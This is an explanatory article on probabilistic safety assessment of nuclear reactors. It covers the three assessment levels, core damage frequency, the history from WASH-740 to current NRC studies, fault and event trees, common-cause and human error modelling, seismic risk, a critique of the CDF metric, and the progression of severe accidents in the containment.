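# The three levels of probabilistic safety assessment for nuclear reactors, and risk metrics such as core damage frequency

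## What a reactor safety assessment calculates, and why it has three levels

A probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) of a nuclear reactor is a model that lists the accidents the plant could have and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. American engineers call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes the method as three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? According to the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, modern assessments include a fourth question about how much confidence the answers deserve.

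Regulators still require an older method, in which reactor designers choose a fixed set of accidents, such as a large pipe break, assume pessimistic conditions, and show that the plant can handle each one. A PSA also covers accidents that the designers didn't plan for, including those in which several safety systems fail at once.

### The hazard inside the fuel

A power reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms, mostly uranium. The fragments, called fission products, stay in the fuel, and many of them are intensely radioactive. Two that are especially important in accidents are iodine-131, which loses half its activity in eight days, and caesium-137, which takes about thirty years.

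Control rods can stop the splitting of atoms within seconds, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown, between 1 and 2 percent an hour later, and around half a percent after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil off more than twenty tonnes of water an hour. So the plant needs working pumps, a supply of water and usually electricity long after shutdown. If cooling fails for long enough, the water level drops below the top of the fuel, and the fuel overheats and begins to break up. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, fuel first melted some 40 minutes after it was first uncovered, and began to move on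 a large scale 80 minutes after that.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) lists four physical barriers between the fission products and the outside air: the ceramic fuel pellet, the metal tube (cladding) around the pellets, the closed circuit of vessel and pipes that holds the cooling water, and the containment, a strong and nearly airtight building around the reactor. Distance from towns and evacuation plans provide further protection.

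One cause can defeat several barriers, so multiplying the four barriers' individual failure probabilities would understate the risk. A loss of cooling destroys the pellets and the cladding together, and the molten fuel may then damage the vessel and the containment. Some faults open a path around the containment. Much of the work in a PSA goes into finding such connections.

### What each level takes in and hands on

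Level 1 starts from an initiating event, the first fault or outside shock that disturbs the plant, such as a pipe break or a loss of grid power. Analysts draw an event tree, a branching diagram of what happens next as each safety function works or fails. They get the probability that a system fails at each branch from a fault tree, a logic diagram of the component failures and human errors that would make it fail. Many paths end in a safe recovery, and the others end in core damage, a state in which the fuel has broken down so far that the radioactive material freed from it could seriously harm the public if it got out. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage.

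Level 2 starts with the damaged core and follows the accident through the containment. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* gives two examples of the physical questions involved, which are whether steam generator tubes rupture and whether the core debris lies in a shape that water can cool. Level 2 produces a set of possible releases, each with a frequency and a source term, meaning the amount, chemical make-up, timing and height of the radioactive release. Regulators are most interested in the large early release, a big, rapid escape from the containment before people nearby have had time to take protective action, so that early deaths are possible.

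Level 3 estimates the effects of the release on people and land. It uses data on wind and rain, where people live and how the surrounding land is used, along with assumptions about how quickly people leave. It calculates early deaths and injuries, later cancers, and the costs of evacuation, lost property and decontamination. Only Level 3 gives the risk to the public in the ordinary sense, which covers both how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do.

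Each level's output is the condition from which the next one starts, and the arithmetic of the chain is short:

R = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ × pᵢⱼ × cⱼ

Here fᵢ is the frequency of core damage accidents of type i (Level 1), pᵢⱼ is the probability that such an accident leads to a release of type j (Level 2), and cⱼ is the average harm from such a release (Level 3). The core damage frequency is the sum of the fᵢ.

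Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, assessed one American reactor, as it stood in 2012, at all three levels. The figures below cover only periods when the reactor is shut down, and only faults that start in normal plant systems or the grid. A value of 10⁻⁵ means one in 100,000.

| Quantity | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
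| Large release frequency (any timing) | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Large early release frequency | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Average individual risk of later cancer death, within 10 miles | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Average individual risk of early death, within about a mile of the site boundary | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |

About 4 percent of the core damage accidents in this model lead to a large early release, while nearly half lead to a large release at some time. The late releases cause cancers and economic loss but no early deaths. Dividing the cancer figure by the core damage frequency gives the average risk from a single core damage accident, which is roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance that a person living within ten miles will die of cancer as a result.

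The levels divide the work by expertise. Level 1 covers pump reliability and the habits of control-room crews, Level 2 covers molten metal and steam, and Level 3 covers weather and medicine. The division also lets a regulator stop before Level 3. NRC staff do this when they decide about individual plants, comparing the results of Level 1 and a limited Level 2 with numerical targets. A later section explains how targets for the earlier levels came to stand in for health risk.

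People still disagree about whether an assessment can stop before Level 3. In *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report*, Anderson (2026) opposed wide use of full Level 3 assessments for existing plants on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's association. She noted that the fleet meets the NRC's safety goals by large margins, and asked for a defined regulatory purpose before anyone spends more money. The institute represents the companies that would pay for the assessments, but its request is reasonable, and the figures from Wood and colleagues are far below the NRC's health limits.

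### From a worst case to a chain of probabilities

WASH-740, the first well-known American study of a reactor catastrophe, covered only the last link of this chain, the harm a release would do. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor as regulator, published it in 1957, when companies were hesitating to build reactors because nobody knew how large the claims after an accident might be. WASH-740 assumed that half the core of a large reactor escaped into the air, with no containment and in the worst weather, and estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. It did not examine which failures could cause such a release. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the study helped persuade Congress to limit operators' liability that same year. It was much less useful to engineers, because a worst case does not show whether a second pump would improve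 safety more than a thicker wall.

In 1967 the British safety engineer F. R. Farmer proposed considering the whole range of accidents, each with its likelihood, instead of sorting them into credible and incredible ones. The push to do this for American plants came from a scandal over small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, which suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach the core as designers had assumed. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the results quiet, but they came out, and Senator John Pastore asked for a quantified, probabilistic evaluation of reactor safety.

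Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work from 1972, and it appeared in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, WASH-1400. It was the first PSA of a nuclear plant, and it linked all three stages, from faults to core damage, from core damage to release, and from release to health effects. It also made core damage frequency a standard measure. The study found that small leaks of cooling water and fairly ordinary disturbances contributed most to that frequency.

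A review group under Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that WASH-1400 had greatly understated its uncertainties, though the group approved of the method. The NRC told its staff not to rely on the numbers uncritically. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 was of a type that WASH-1400 had identified as a leading contributor to risk. One accident cannot confirm an estimated frequency, but this one showed that the list of accident sequences was useful, and official inquiries afterwards urged the NRC to use the method more. The agency repeated the exercise for five plants in 1990 and then sponsored no new Level 3 assessment for decades. The NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026) announces a draft summary, issued in May 2026, that completes the next assessment, a study of a site with two reactors.

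### Frequency, probability and uncertain estimates

Accident frequencies are given per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. A hundred reactors running for ten years make 1,000 reactor-years. If each reactor had a core damage frequency of 10⁻³ per reactor-year, the expected number of core damage accidents over that time would be one.

Expecting one accident is different from being sure of one. If accidents strike independently at a constant average rate λ, the probability of at least one in a time T is

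P = 1 − e^(−λT)

With λT equal to 1, as in the example, P is 63 percent, so the chance of no accident is better than one in three. When λT is small, P is almost exactly λT. For a loss of grid power with a frequency of 0.05 per year, the probability in one year is 0.0488. At 10⁻⁴ per year, the frequency and the one-year probability agree to four digits. This is why people in the field use "frequency" and "probability" interchangeably for rare accidents, which does little harm as long as the period is short.

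Siu and colleagues warn against treating a frequency as a schedule. An event with a frequency of 0.05 per year occurs every twenty years on average, but the gaps vary. For a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, the average gap is 10,000 years, far longer than any plant will operate, so the number is useful mainly for calculating probabilities over periods that matter. In their example, about a hundred American reactors with an average core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year have a combined frequency of 5 × 10⁻³ per year, or about a 5 percent chance of core damage somewhere in the country over ten years if nothing changes.

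Nobody knows the true core damage frequency of a plant, so a proper assessment gives a probability distribution over its possible values. The analysts think there is a 95 percent chance that the true frequency is below the 95th percentile of this distribution. These probabilities express uncertainty about the frequency. Even if someone knew the frequency exactly, whether an accident happens next year would still be a matter of chance.

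The mean of such a spread can be well above the most likely value. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose estimated frequency has a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁶ and a 95th of 10⁻⁴, with a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve). The most likely value is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and the median is 10⁻⁵, but the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ because the few very high values raise it. The analysts in this example think there is a 76 percent chance that the true frequency is lower than the mean.

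The NRC nevertheless compares means with its guidelines. A mean is a single number that is easy to calculate, and unlike the median, it is sensitive to the highest values in the distribution. For rare accidents, the mean annual frequency is also very nearly the overall probability of an accident next year, taking into account the analyst's uncertainty about the frequency.

The ranges between published percentiles tend to be too narrow because they usually reflect uncertainty about the inputs, such as pump failure rates, but not about whether the model itself is right. In the shutdown study by Wood and colleagues, the 95th percentile is about twelve times the 5th for a version of the plant with added backup equipment, and that range covers only input uncertainty.

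### Scope

A reader has to know what went into two totals before comparing them. The NRC lists five things that define the scope of an assessment: the sources of radioactivity (the reactor alone, or stored spent fuel as well), the people exposed, the operating state of the plant, the kinds of initiating event, and how many of the three levels the analysts carried out.

The calculated risk depends heavily on which kinds of initiating event an assessment includes. The narrowest assessments cover internal events, chiefly equipment faults and operator errors. Wider ones add fires and floods that start inside the plant, then earthquakes, high winds and floods from outside. For one reactor at power, *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a total release frequency of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year from internal events and internal floods. Adding fires,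 earthquakes and high winds more than doubles it, to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

That second total describes the reactor as of 2012. Accounting for later changes, including portable backup equipment and new pump seals, lowers it to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. These figures are for a year of continuous running. The reactor runs for 93 percent of a calendar year, so a calendar-year figure is 7 percent lower, and it still omits the risk during shutdown.

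Early assessments mostly left out the risk from a reactor that is shut down. Around 1990, a French study found that core damage during low power and shutdown could, under some conditions, be about as frequent as at full power. During shutdown, the fuel still produces decay heat, maintenance crews have taken safety equipment out of service, the water level may be low for part of the work, and the containment may be open.

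Comparing core damage estimates without checking their scope can be misleading. WASH-1400 estimated about 5 × 10⁻³ core damage accidents per year for a fleet of 100 reactors, the same as the modern figure that Siu and colleagues give. But the modern figure includes fires, internal floods and earthquakes, for which the 1975 study did not calculate a contribution. Siu and colleagues call the match largely a coincidence, so it is not evidence of four decades without progress.

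An assessment labeled "full-scope" may still omit some risks. The NRC describes its new two-reactor study as covering all hazards and all operating modes, but Wood and colleagues state that the project calculated shutdown risk only from internal events. The study also excludes sabotage.

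## Level 1: from an initiating event to a damaged core

For a Level 1 assessment, Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project*, modeled internal events at full power for one pressurized water reactor at the two-reactor site that the NRC has been studying. In this type of reactor, high-pressure water carries heat from the core into steam generators, where it flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them. After a shutdown, the steam generators can keep removing decay heat as long as something pumps water into them. Two of the three auxiliary pumps that do this have electric motors. The third runs on steam, so it can work in a blackout.

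### Initiating events and their frequencies

Analysts first list the events that could disrupt a running plant, and group those that require the same response. Hunter and colleagues identified 36 groups. The frequent events are mundane, such as turbine trips, at 0.17 per year of running, and losses of the main feedwater supply, at 0.066. A medium-sized pipe break has a frequency of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ and a large one 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

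The analysts calculate some of the frequencies, such as that for losing a cooling water system, from fault trees. Many others come from counting past events. American pressurized water reactors lost a vital electrical bus (a distribution point for power inside the plant) twice in 1,148 years of running between 1992 and 2010. For n events in T years, the analysts estimate the frequency as

λ = (n + ½) / T

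which here gives 2.2 × 10⁻³ per year. The extra half comes from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption in Bayesian statistics that adds very little information of its own. It matters most when n is zero. The study's frequency for small pipe breaks, 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, equals half an event divided by 1,360 years, which is what the formula gives for a clean record.

When plants clearly differ, analysts combine a plant's own record with that of the fleet. The fleet lost main feedwater 75 times in 1,090 years, or 0.069 times per year. The reactor in the study had one such event in 16.6 years and its twin had five in 16.5, so their raw rates are 0.06 and 0.30 per year. Hunter and colleagues fitted a distribution to the variation between plants and used it to adjust each plant's rate toward the fleet average, which gave 0.066 for the reactor and 0.146 for its twin.

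The rarest initiating events happen too seldom for analysts to estimate their frequencies by counting alone. The frequency of large pipe breaks rests partly on expert judgment, and the figure for a ruptured reactor vessel, 10⁻⁷, is a placeholder close to the one in WASH-1400. Even with good records, analysts have to decide what counts as one event. The study's data source counts a grid failure once for every reactor it affects, while a Westinghouse method counts it only once and gives a much lower frequency. Grid failures contribute 29 percent of the study's CDF, so this choice affects the result substantially.

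### Success criteria

For each group of events, analysts determine the minimum equipment needed to prevent core damage, called the success criterion. They simulate the flow of water, steam and heat through the plant with fewer and fewer pumps available, until the fuel crosses the limit that defines core damage. In the model of Hunter and colleagues, shutdown cooling needs one of two trains (independent sets of equipment), and the service water system needs two of the three pumps in either train.

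The same simulations show how long the operators have to act. After a pipe break 2.5 to 3 inches across, with the high-pressure injection pumps out of action, the crew has about 25 minutes to bring the pressure down so that other pumps can take over. Analysts usually follow an accident for 24 hours, but in the simulations some steam generator tube ruptures led to core damage shortly after 30 hours. Hunter and colleagues therefore extended the analysis to 72 hours for most sequences that were safe but still unstable at 24 hours. This made little difference to the total.

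Success criteria are binary, so a system that delivers slightly less water than required counts as failed, even if the core might have survived.

### Event trees

A hypothetical plant with two emergency diesel generators loses grid power 3 × 10⁻² times a year, or about once in 33 years. Its event tree for this accident has two branch points and three ends. The first branch point is whether at least one diesel supplies power. The second, reached only if neither does, is whether power returns before the core overheats. Both diesels fail with probability 10⁻³, and power then fails to return in time with probability 0.2.

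| Path after a loss of grid power | Frequency per year | End state |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel works | 3 × 10⁻² | Safe |
| Both fail, power returns in time | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Safe |
| Both fail, power does not return in time | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |

The probability at each branch depends on the events before it. The 0.2 applies to a plant that has lost the grid and both diesels, and a different figure might apply if one diesel had run for six hours before failing.

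Real event trees have more branches. In the model of Hunter and colleagues, the sequence that contributes most to core damage frequency starts with a grid failure. The reactor shuts down, but neither diesel generator supplies power. The steam-driven pump feeds the steam generators, any relief valves that opened close again, and the seals on the main coolant pumps leak only slowly. Power does not return within two hours, which the analysts count as core damage.

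The two-hour limit is the design life of a set of batteries in the turbine building, which the crew needs to operate some of the breakers that reconnect the plant to the grid. The plant had no procedure for managing without these batteries, so the analysts gave no credit for recovery after two hours. This sequence and its counterparts for other kinds of grid loss, which depend on the same assumption, make up about 48 percent of the CDF. Hunter and colleagues call the assumption potentially conservative, meaning that it may overstate the risk, and note that a written procedure would let analysts claim some credit for later recovery.

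### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

To calculate the probability that a system fails, analysts put the failure at the top of a fault tree and work down to its causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. A diesel generator supplies no power if it fails to start, stops running, or is out of service for maintenance. Hunter and colleagues give these events probabilities of 0.003, 0.033 (over 24 hours) and 0.013, respectively. The generator is also useless if a breaker sticks and doesn't disconnect the dead grid supply, or if there is a failure in the sequencer, the device that connects equipment to the generator in the right order. The tree stops at basic events like these, whose probabilities analysts can take from data or estimate.

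The same basic event often appears in several places. Suppose a system has two pumps, A and B, either of which is enough, and both need cooling water from C. Let each letter stand for the failure of that part. The system fails if A or C fails and B or C fails. Writing "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication,

(A + C)(B + C) = AB + AC + BC + CC = AB + C

CC is the same event as C, and AC and BC drop out because C alone makes the system fail. This leaves AB and C as the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that make the system fail. If A and B each have a probability of 0.01 and C has a probability of 0.001, the system fails with a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻³. Calculating a failure probability of 0.011 for each pump with its cooling water and multiplying the two would give 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about a ninth of the correct value.

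Software does this algebra for whole accident sequences, combining the fault trees of the failed systems to find the components they share. A cut set for a sequence contains an initiating event and the further failures that turn it into core damage. The cut set that contributes most to the CDF in the study by Hunter and colleagues begins when all six pumps of the service water system fail together. This system cools the emergency injection pumps, and cooling for the seals of the main coolant pumps also depends on it. A single failure can therefore open a leak in the reactor's cooling circuit and disable the pumps that would replace the lost water. The six pumps fail together 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, and the seals then fail with probability 0.2. Multiplying the two gives about 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ per year, nearly a tenth of the CDF.

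### Common-cause failures

If each of the hypothetical plant's diesels is unavailable 2 percent of the time, and they fail independently, both are unavailable with probability 0.02², or 4 × 10⁻⁴. But two machines of the same make can share a design fault, a bad batch of fuel, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share β of each machine's failures disables both. If each has an unavailability q,

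P(both fail) = [(1 − β)q]² + βq

With q = 0.02 and β = 0.03, the independent part is 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ and the common-cause part is 6.0 × 10⁻⁴. The sum is 9.8 × 10⁻⁴, rounded to 10⁻³ in the event tree. A common-cause share of only 3 percent more than doubles the probability. Adding a third diesel of the same kind would lower it only to about 6 × 10⁻⁴ if the shared causes disable all three, whereas three independent diesels would bring it down to 8 × 10⁻⁶.

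Common-cause failure has a larger effect on the breakers in the study by Hunter and colleagues. Each diesel can take over only after its breaker opens, and each breaker sticks with probability 5.35 × 10⁻³. If the breakers failed independently, both would stick with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The analysts estimate that both stick from a common cause with probability 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is twelve times as high. Multiplying this by the frequency of grid failures, 1.23 × 10⁻² per year, gives the frequency of the second-largest cut set, 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

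The study uses a more detailed method than the beta factor, with separate shares for failures of two, three or more components. Data on large groups are very sparse. Hunter and colleagues report that the records behind the pump estimates contain 15 events in which components failed together while running, and only one definitely involved three pumps. The leading cut set has six pumps failing at once. Analysts estimate its likelihood by extrapolating from small groups to large ones, and according to the study, operating data cannot easily confirm the result. The estimate is better read as a sign that this system deserves attention than as a measured rate.

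### Human error

Some human errors come before the accident, such as leaving a valve closed after a test. Others come during it, when the crew has to work out what is happening and act. For actions with little time to spare, Hunter and colleagues used a method based on experiments with crews in control-room simulators. The probability that a crew fails to decide in time is

P = 1 − Φ( ln[(T − Tₘ) / T₅₀] / σ )

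where T is the time available, Tₘ the time needed to carry out the action, T₅₀ the time a median crew takes to decide, and σ a measure of how much crews differ. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In one case, the seals of the main coolant pumps lose their cooling water. The crew has 15 minutes to bring in a different pump, the work takes 5 minutes, and a median crew needs 5 minutes to decide. With σ at 0.57, P is 0.11, and the chance of a slip during the action raises the total to 0.12. In the medium pipe break described earlier, the crew has 25 minutes, but a median crew takes 22 minutes to decide and one more to act, so the probability of failure is 0.44. Both probabilities are far larger than the failure probabilities of most pumps and valves.

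One error also makes the next more likely, because a crew that has misread the situation may go on misreading it. If the steam generators receive no water, the crew can still inject cold water into the reactor and let hot water out through relief valves, a method called feed and bleed. Hunter and colleagues estimate the probability of failing to start feed and bleed at 0.058. If the failure follows a closely related error, they raise the estimate to 0.53, halfway between 0.058 and 1. Treating the two errors as independent would understate the probability of both occurring by a factor of about nine.

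There is no good way to check such numbers against reality. Accidents that threaten the core are too rare to provide statistics, and simulator tests are a poor substitute because the crew knows that something is about to go wrong.

### Adding up the sequences

The hypothetical plant has two other initiating events. After a small pipe break, pumps must replace the lost water with water from a tank, and when the tank runs low, the crew must switch the pumps to water that has collected at the bottom of the containment. After a steam generator tube rupture, reactor water leaks into the steam side, and the crew has to isolate the damaged steam generator and lower the pressure.

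| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Probability of core damage, given the event | Contribution to CDF per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 3 × 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Small pipe break | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 4 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| **Total** | | | **1 × 10⁻⁵** |

Without common-cause failures, the contribution from grid loss would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and the total 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. An analyst who left them out would miss more than a third of the risk and wrongly rank the small pipe break as the largest contributor.

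The hypothetical plant's frequency of grid loss is close to the real one. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, the frequencies of the four kinds of grid loss add up to 2.9 × 10⁻² per year. The study's frequency for small pipe breaks is about a fifth of the hypothetical plant's, and its frequency for tube ruptures is about a third.

A real model has too many cut sets to keep them all, so the software discards those below a cutoff frequency. Analysts then lower the cutoff to check whether the total CDF levels off. In the model by Hunter and colleagues, which contains over 5,000 basic events, a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ per year gave 10,701 cut sets and a CDF of 6.20 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering the cutoff to 10⁻¹³ gave 437,072 cut sets and a CDF of 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. Keeping about 40 times as many cut sets raised the CDF by less than 4 percent, which suggests that the discarded ones matter little to the calculated total.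 This check doesn't cover accidents left out of the model.

Losses of grid power account for 62 percent of the study's CDF and loss of service water for another 14 percent. Large pipe breaks, the classic accident in older design rules, contribute less than 0.1 percent. Siu and colleagues report that the first assessments also produced surprises, drawing attention to human error, common-cause failures and the auxiliary feedwater system, which engineers at the time did not class as safety equipment. They add that the leading contributors vary from plant to plant with details of design and operation.

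Engineers also use the finished model to rank equipment. One common measure, risk achievement worth, is the CDF calculated with a component certain to be unavailable, divided by the ordinary CDF. When one of the hypothetical plant's diesels is out for repair, the probability that both are unavailable rises from 10⁻³ to 0.02, and the contribution from grid loss rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The CDF is then about twelve times its usual value until the diesel returns to service, but an annual CDF averages this temporary increase over the year.

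### Earthquakes

Earthquakes vary in strength and shake every component at once, so analysts need an extra step. The *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), has separate parts for earthquakes, fires, high winds and floods.

The calculation combines two curves. Seismologists supply a hazard curve H(a), the yearly frequency of ground shaking stronger than a, usually stated as a fraction of gravity, g. Structural engineers supply a fragility curve F(a) for each important component, the probability that it fails at shaking a. They usually assume

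F(a) = Φ( ln(a / A₅₀) / s )

where A₅₀ is the shaking at which the component has an even chance of failing and s expresses the spread around it. The component's yearly failure frequency is then

∫ F(a) × (−dH/da) da

In practice, analysts cut the range into bands and add them up. For an invented component with A₅₀ = 0.9 g and s = 0.4, three bands might look like this:

| Typical shaking in the band | Frequency per year | Probability of failure | Product |
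|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00009 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.5 g | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.07 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9 g | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The sum is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and over half of it comes from the rarest band. To get a CDF, analysts work through the event trees once for each band, using the failure probabilities for that level of shaking. In the stronger bands, the earthquake has probably already cut off grid power. Two identical diesel generators bolted to the same floor undergo nearly the same motion, so analysts often assume that either both fail or neither does. At 0.9 g, this assumption makes the probability of losing both 0.5, instead of the 0.25 it would be if they failed independently.

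### Whether averages understate the risk

The calculations for the hypothetical plant multiply an average frequency of events by an average probability that the protections fail. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, a preprint, argue that this makes every published CDF too low. Let λ be the frequency of initiating events at a given moment, and let U be 1 when the protections are down and 0 when they are up. Under steady conditions, with E for the average,

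CDF = E[λU] = E[λ] × E[U] + cov(λ, U)

The covariance is positive when initiating events tend to be more frequent while the protections are more often down. Wortman and colleagues say that standard practice keeps the product of averages and drops the covariance. They argue that the covariance can never be negative, since an initiating event may break the protections but never repairs them, and that nobody has the data to estimate it. They conclude that regulators should stop using CDF and rely on prescriptive rules.

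A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose conditions are calm 99 percent of the time, with 0.01 initiating events a year and an unavailability of 10⁻⁴. For the remaining 1 percent there are storms, in which events come at a rate of 1 a year and the unavailability is 10⁻². The average frequency is 0.0199 and the average unavailability 1.99 × 10⁻⁴, and their product is 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The true value is

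0.99 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 1 × 10⁻² ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁴

The product of averages is 25 times too low, and nearly all of the risk falls in the stormy 1 percent of the time.

An analyst can get the right answer from the same sum by treating events in storms as a separate initiating event, with its own frequency and its own unavailability. Event trees exist partly for this purpose, and the earthquake calculation does the same thing band by band. The objection therefore applies to a crude assessment that lumps everything together, but a good assessment avoids it for every dependence that the analysts have modeled.

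The claim that the bias always has the same sign is weaker. The preprint defines U as the state of the protections just before an event arrives, so the covariance excludes damage done by the event itself. Wortman and colleagues note that the product can be exact when events cause protections to fail. Yet their argument about the sign relies on such damage, as does their example of the emergency diesels that the tsunami destroyed at Fukushima. Analysts account for such failures by estimating the probability that the diesels fail given the flood. The covariance can also be negative. For example, if a plant postpones diesel maintenance when a storm is forecast, its protections are in their best condition when the grid is most likely to fail.

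Wortman and colleagues also doubt that a CDF always exists, because they define it as a long-run limit and neither the climate nor the plant stays the same for long enough. This matters less in practice because regulators use the CDF as a rate for the plant as it stands, and analysts revise it when the plant changes.

The objection still holds for dependences that nobody has modeled. Hunter and colleagues give weather-related grid losses their own frequency. They also assume slower repairs after these losses, with a 56 percent chance that power is still out after two hours, compared with 39 percent after a grid fault. But the leading cut sets use the same probability that a diesel stops running, 0.033, whatever caused the grid loss. A storm that also floods the fuel pumps or clogs the air intakes needs separate treatment, and the NRC's project has a separate study of high winds. If that study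 also overlooked such a link, the calculated CDF is too low, and the uncertainty range would not reflect the error.

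## Level 2: from a damaged core to a release of radioactivity

A Level 1 model produces thousands of sequences of events that could damage a core. The amount of radioactivity that then reaches the outside air depends on temperatures, pressures and chemical reactions that nobody can test at full scale. *Overview of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methodology* (Ha, 2006) lists the steps of a Level 2 assessment in order: group the core damage sequences, build an event tree for the containment, analyze the physics at its branches, sort the outcomes into release categories, and estimate a source term for each category.

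### Plant damage states

A plant damage state is a group of core damage sequences that leave the plant in a similar condition, so the accident should continue in a similar way whatever failures caused the damage. Analysts record the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit, which affects how violently the vessel fails, and whether electrical power is available, because most of the equipment that could still help needs it. They also record whether the steam generators have water, whether the containment's sprays and fan coolers can work, and whether the containment is open.

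Hunter and colleagues defined 384 possible states for the reactor in the NRC's two-reactor study, but seven account for 95.5 percent of the CDF. The largest contributor, at 58.8 percent, is a blackout in which the steam generators have run dry. The next, at 17.7 percent, usually starts with the loss of service water and a leak through the seals of the main coolant pumps.

States with neither sprays nor coolers make up about 90 percent of the total. The failures that damage the core, such as a loss of power or service water, usually disable the containment's own cooling too, so it would be far too optimistic to assume that the coolers are as reliable as usual. But the 90 percent figure may be somewhat too high. In about 13 percent of the CDF, power has returned but the crew has failed to restart the equipment, and the model cannot credit sprays or coolers that might then be available.

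The analysts used these groups to choose which accidents to simulate in detail. They ran eight base accidents and 28 variations.

### Inside the vessel

In one simulated blackout, the steam-driven pump feeds the steam generators for four hours, until the batteries run down. The top of the core emerges from the water 13 hours after the accident starts. The uncovered fuel heats up, and its zirconium alloy cladding reacts with steam:

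Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as the temperature rises. Above roughly 1,200 °C, it can heat the fuel faster than radioactive decay does. In the simulation, the cladding passes this temperature at 16 hours. Each kilogram of zirconium that reacts produces 44 grams of hydrogen, so a core with 20 tonnes of zirconium would produce nearly 900 kilograms if all of it reacted.

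The cladding melts at around 1,800 °C. The liquid metal dissolves some of the uranium oxide, which would otherwise stay solid to about 2,800 °C. The mixture runs down, freezes on cooler surfaces and blocks the channels between the rods, and eventually much of it slumps into the bottom of the vessel. At Three Mile Island, about 20 tonnes reached the bottom, but the vessel still contained water and did not fail.

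Meanwhile, hot gas circulates through the pipes. Steel that is very hot and under pressure stretches slowly until it breaks, a process called creep. In the simulation, the hot leg (the pipe that carries water from the vessel to a steam generator) breaks at 17 hours and releases the pressure into the containment. The bottom of the vessel fails at 21 hours. If the steam-driven pump never starts, these events happen much sooner, with the core exposed at 2.4 hours, the hot leg breaking at 4.5 hours and the vessel failing at 7.7 hours.

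### Threats to the containment

If the vessel fails while the pressure inside is still high, steam can blow the melt out in fine droplets, a process called high-pressure melt ejection. The droplets heat the containment's air within seconds, and the metal in them reacts with steam to make more hydrogen, which may burn. The resulting sudden rise in pressure is called direct containment heating. Hunter and colleagues consider vessel failure at very high pressure exceedingly unlikely in their plant, because the hot leg usually breaks first.

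A steam explosion can occur when melt falls into water, breaks into small fragments and gives up its heat almost at once. Analysts once feared that an explosion inside the vessel might throw the vessel's head through the containment roof. An explosion below the vessel could damage the surrounding structure. The study finds that explosions strong enough to break this containment are very unlikely.

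Hydrogen needs oxygen and an ignition source to burn, and too much steam prevents it from burning. Sprays that come on late can therefore leave a flammable mixture by condensing the steam. At Three Mile Island, hydrogen burned inside the containment about ten hours into the accident without breaking it. Hunter and colleagues compare the pressure from an ordinary burn with the strength of the containment, but they assume that a detonation, in which the flame travels faster than sound, always breaks it. This assumption avoids a difficult structural analysis and probably overstates the risk.

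Once the melt reaches the floor, it heats and erodes the concrete. The hot concrete gives off steam and carbon dioxide, which react with metals in the melt to form hydrogen and carbon monoxide. The gases raise the pressure in the building, and the hydrogen and carbon monoxide can burn. The melt may also penetrate the base of the building. In a simulated accident with working coolers, this happens after 129 hours, but less than 1 percent of any of the tracked materials escapes into the air.

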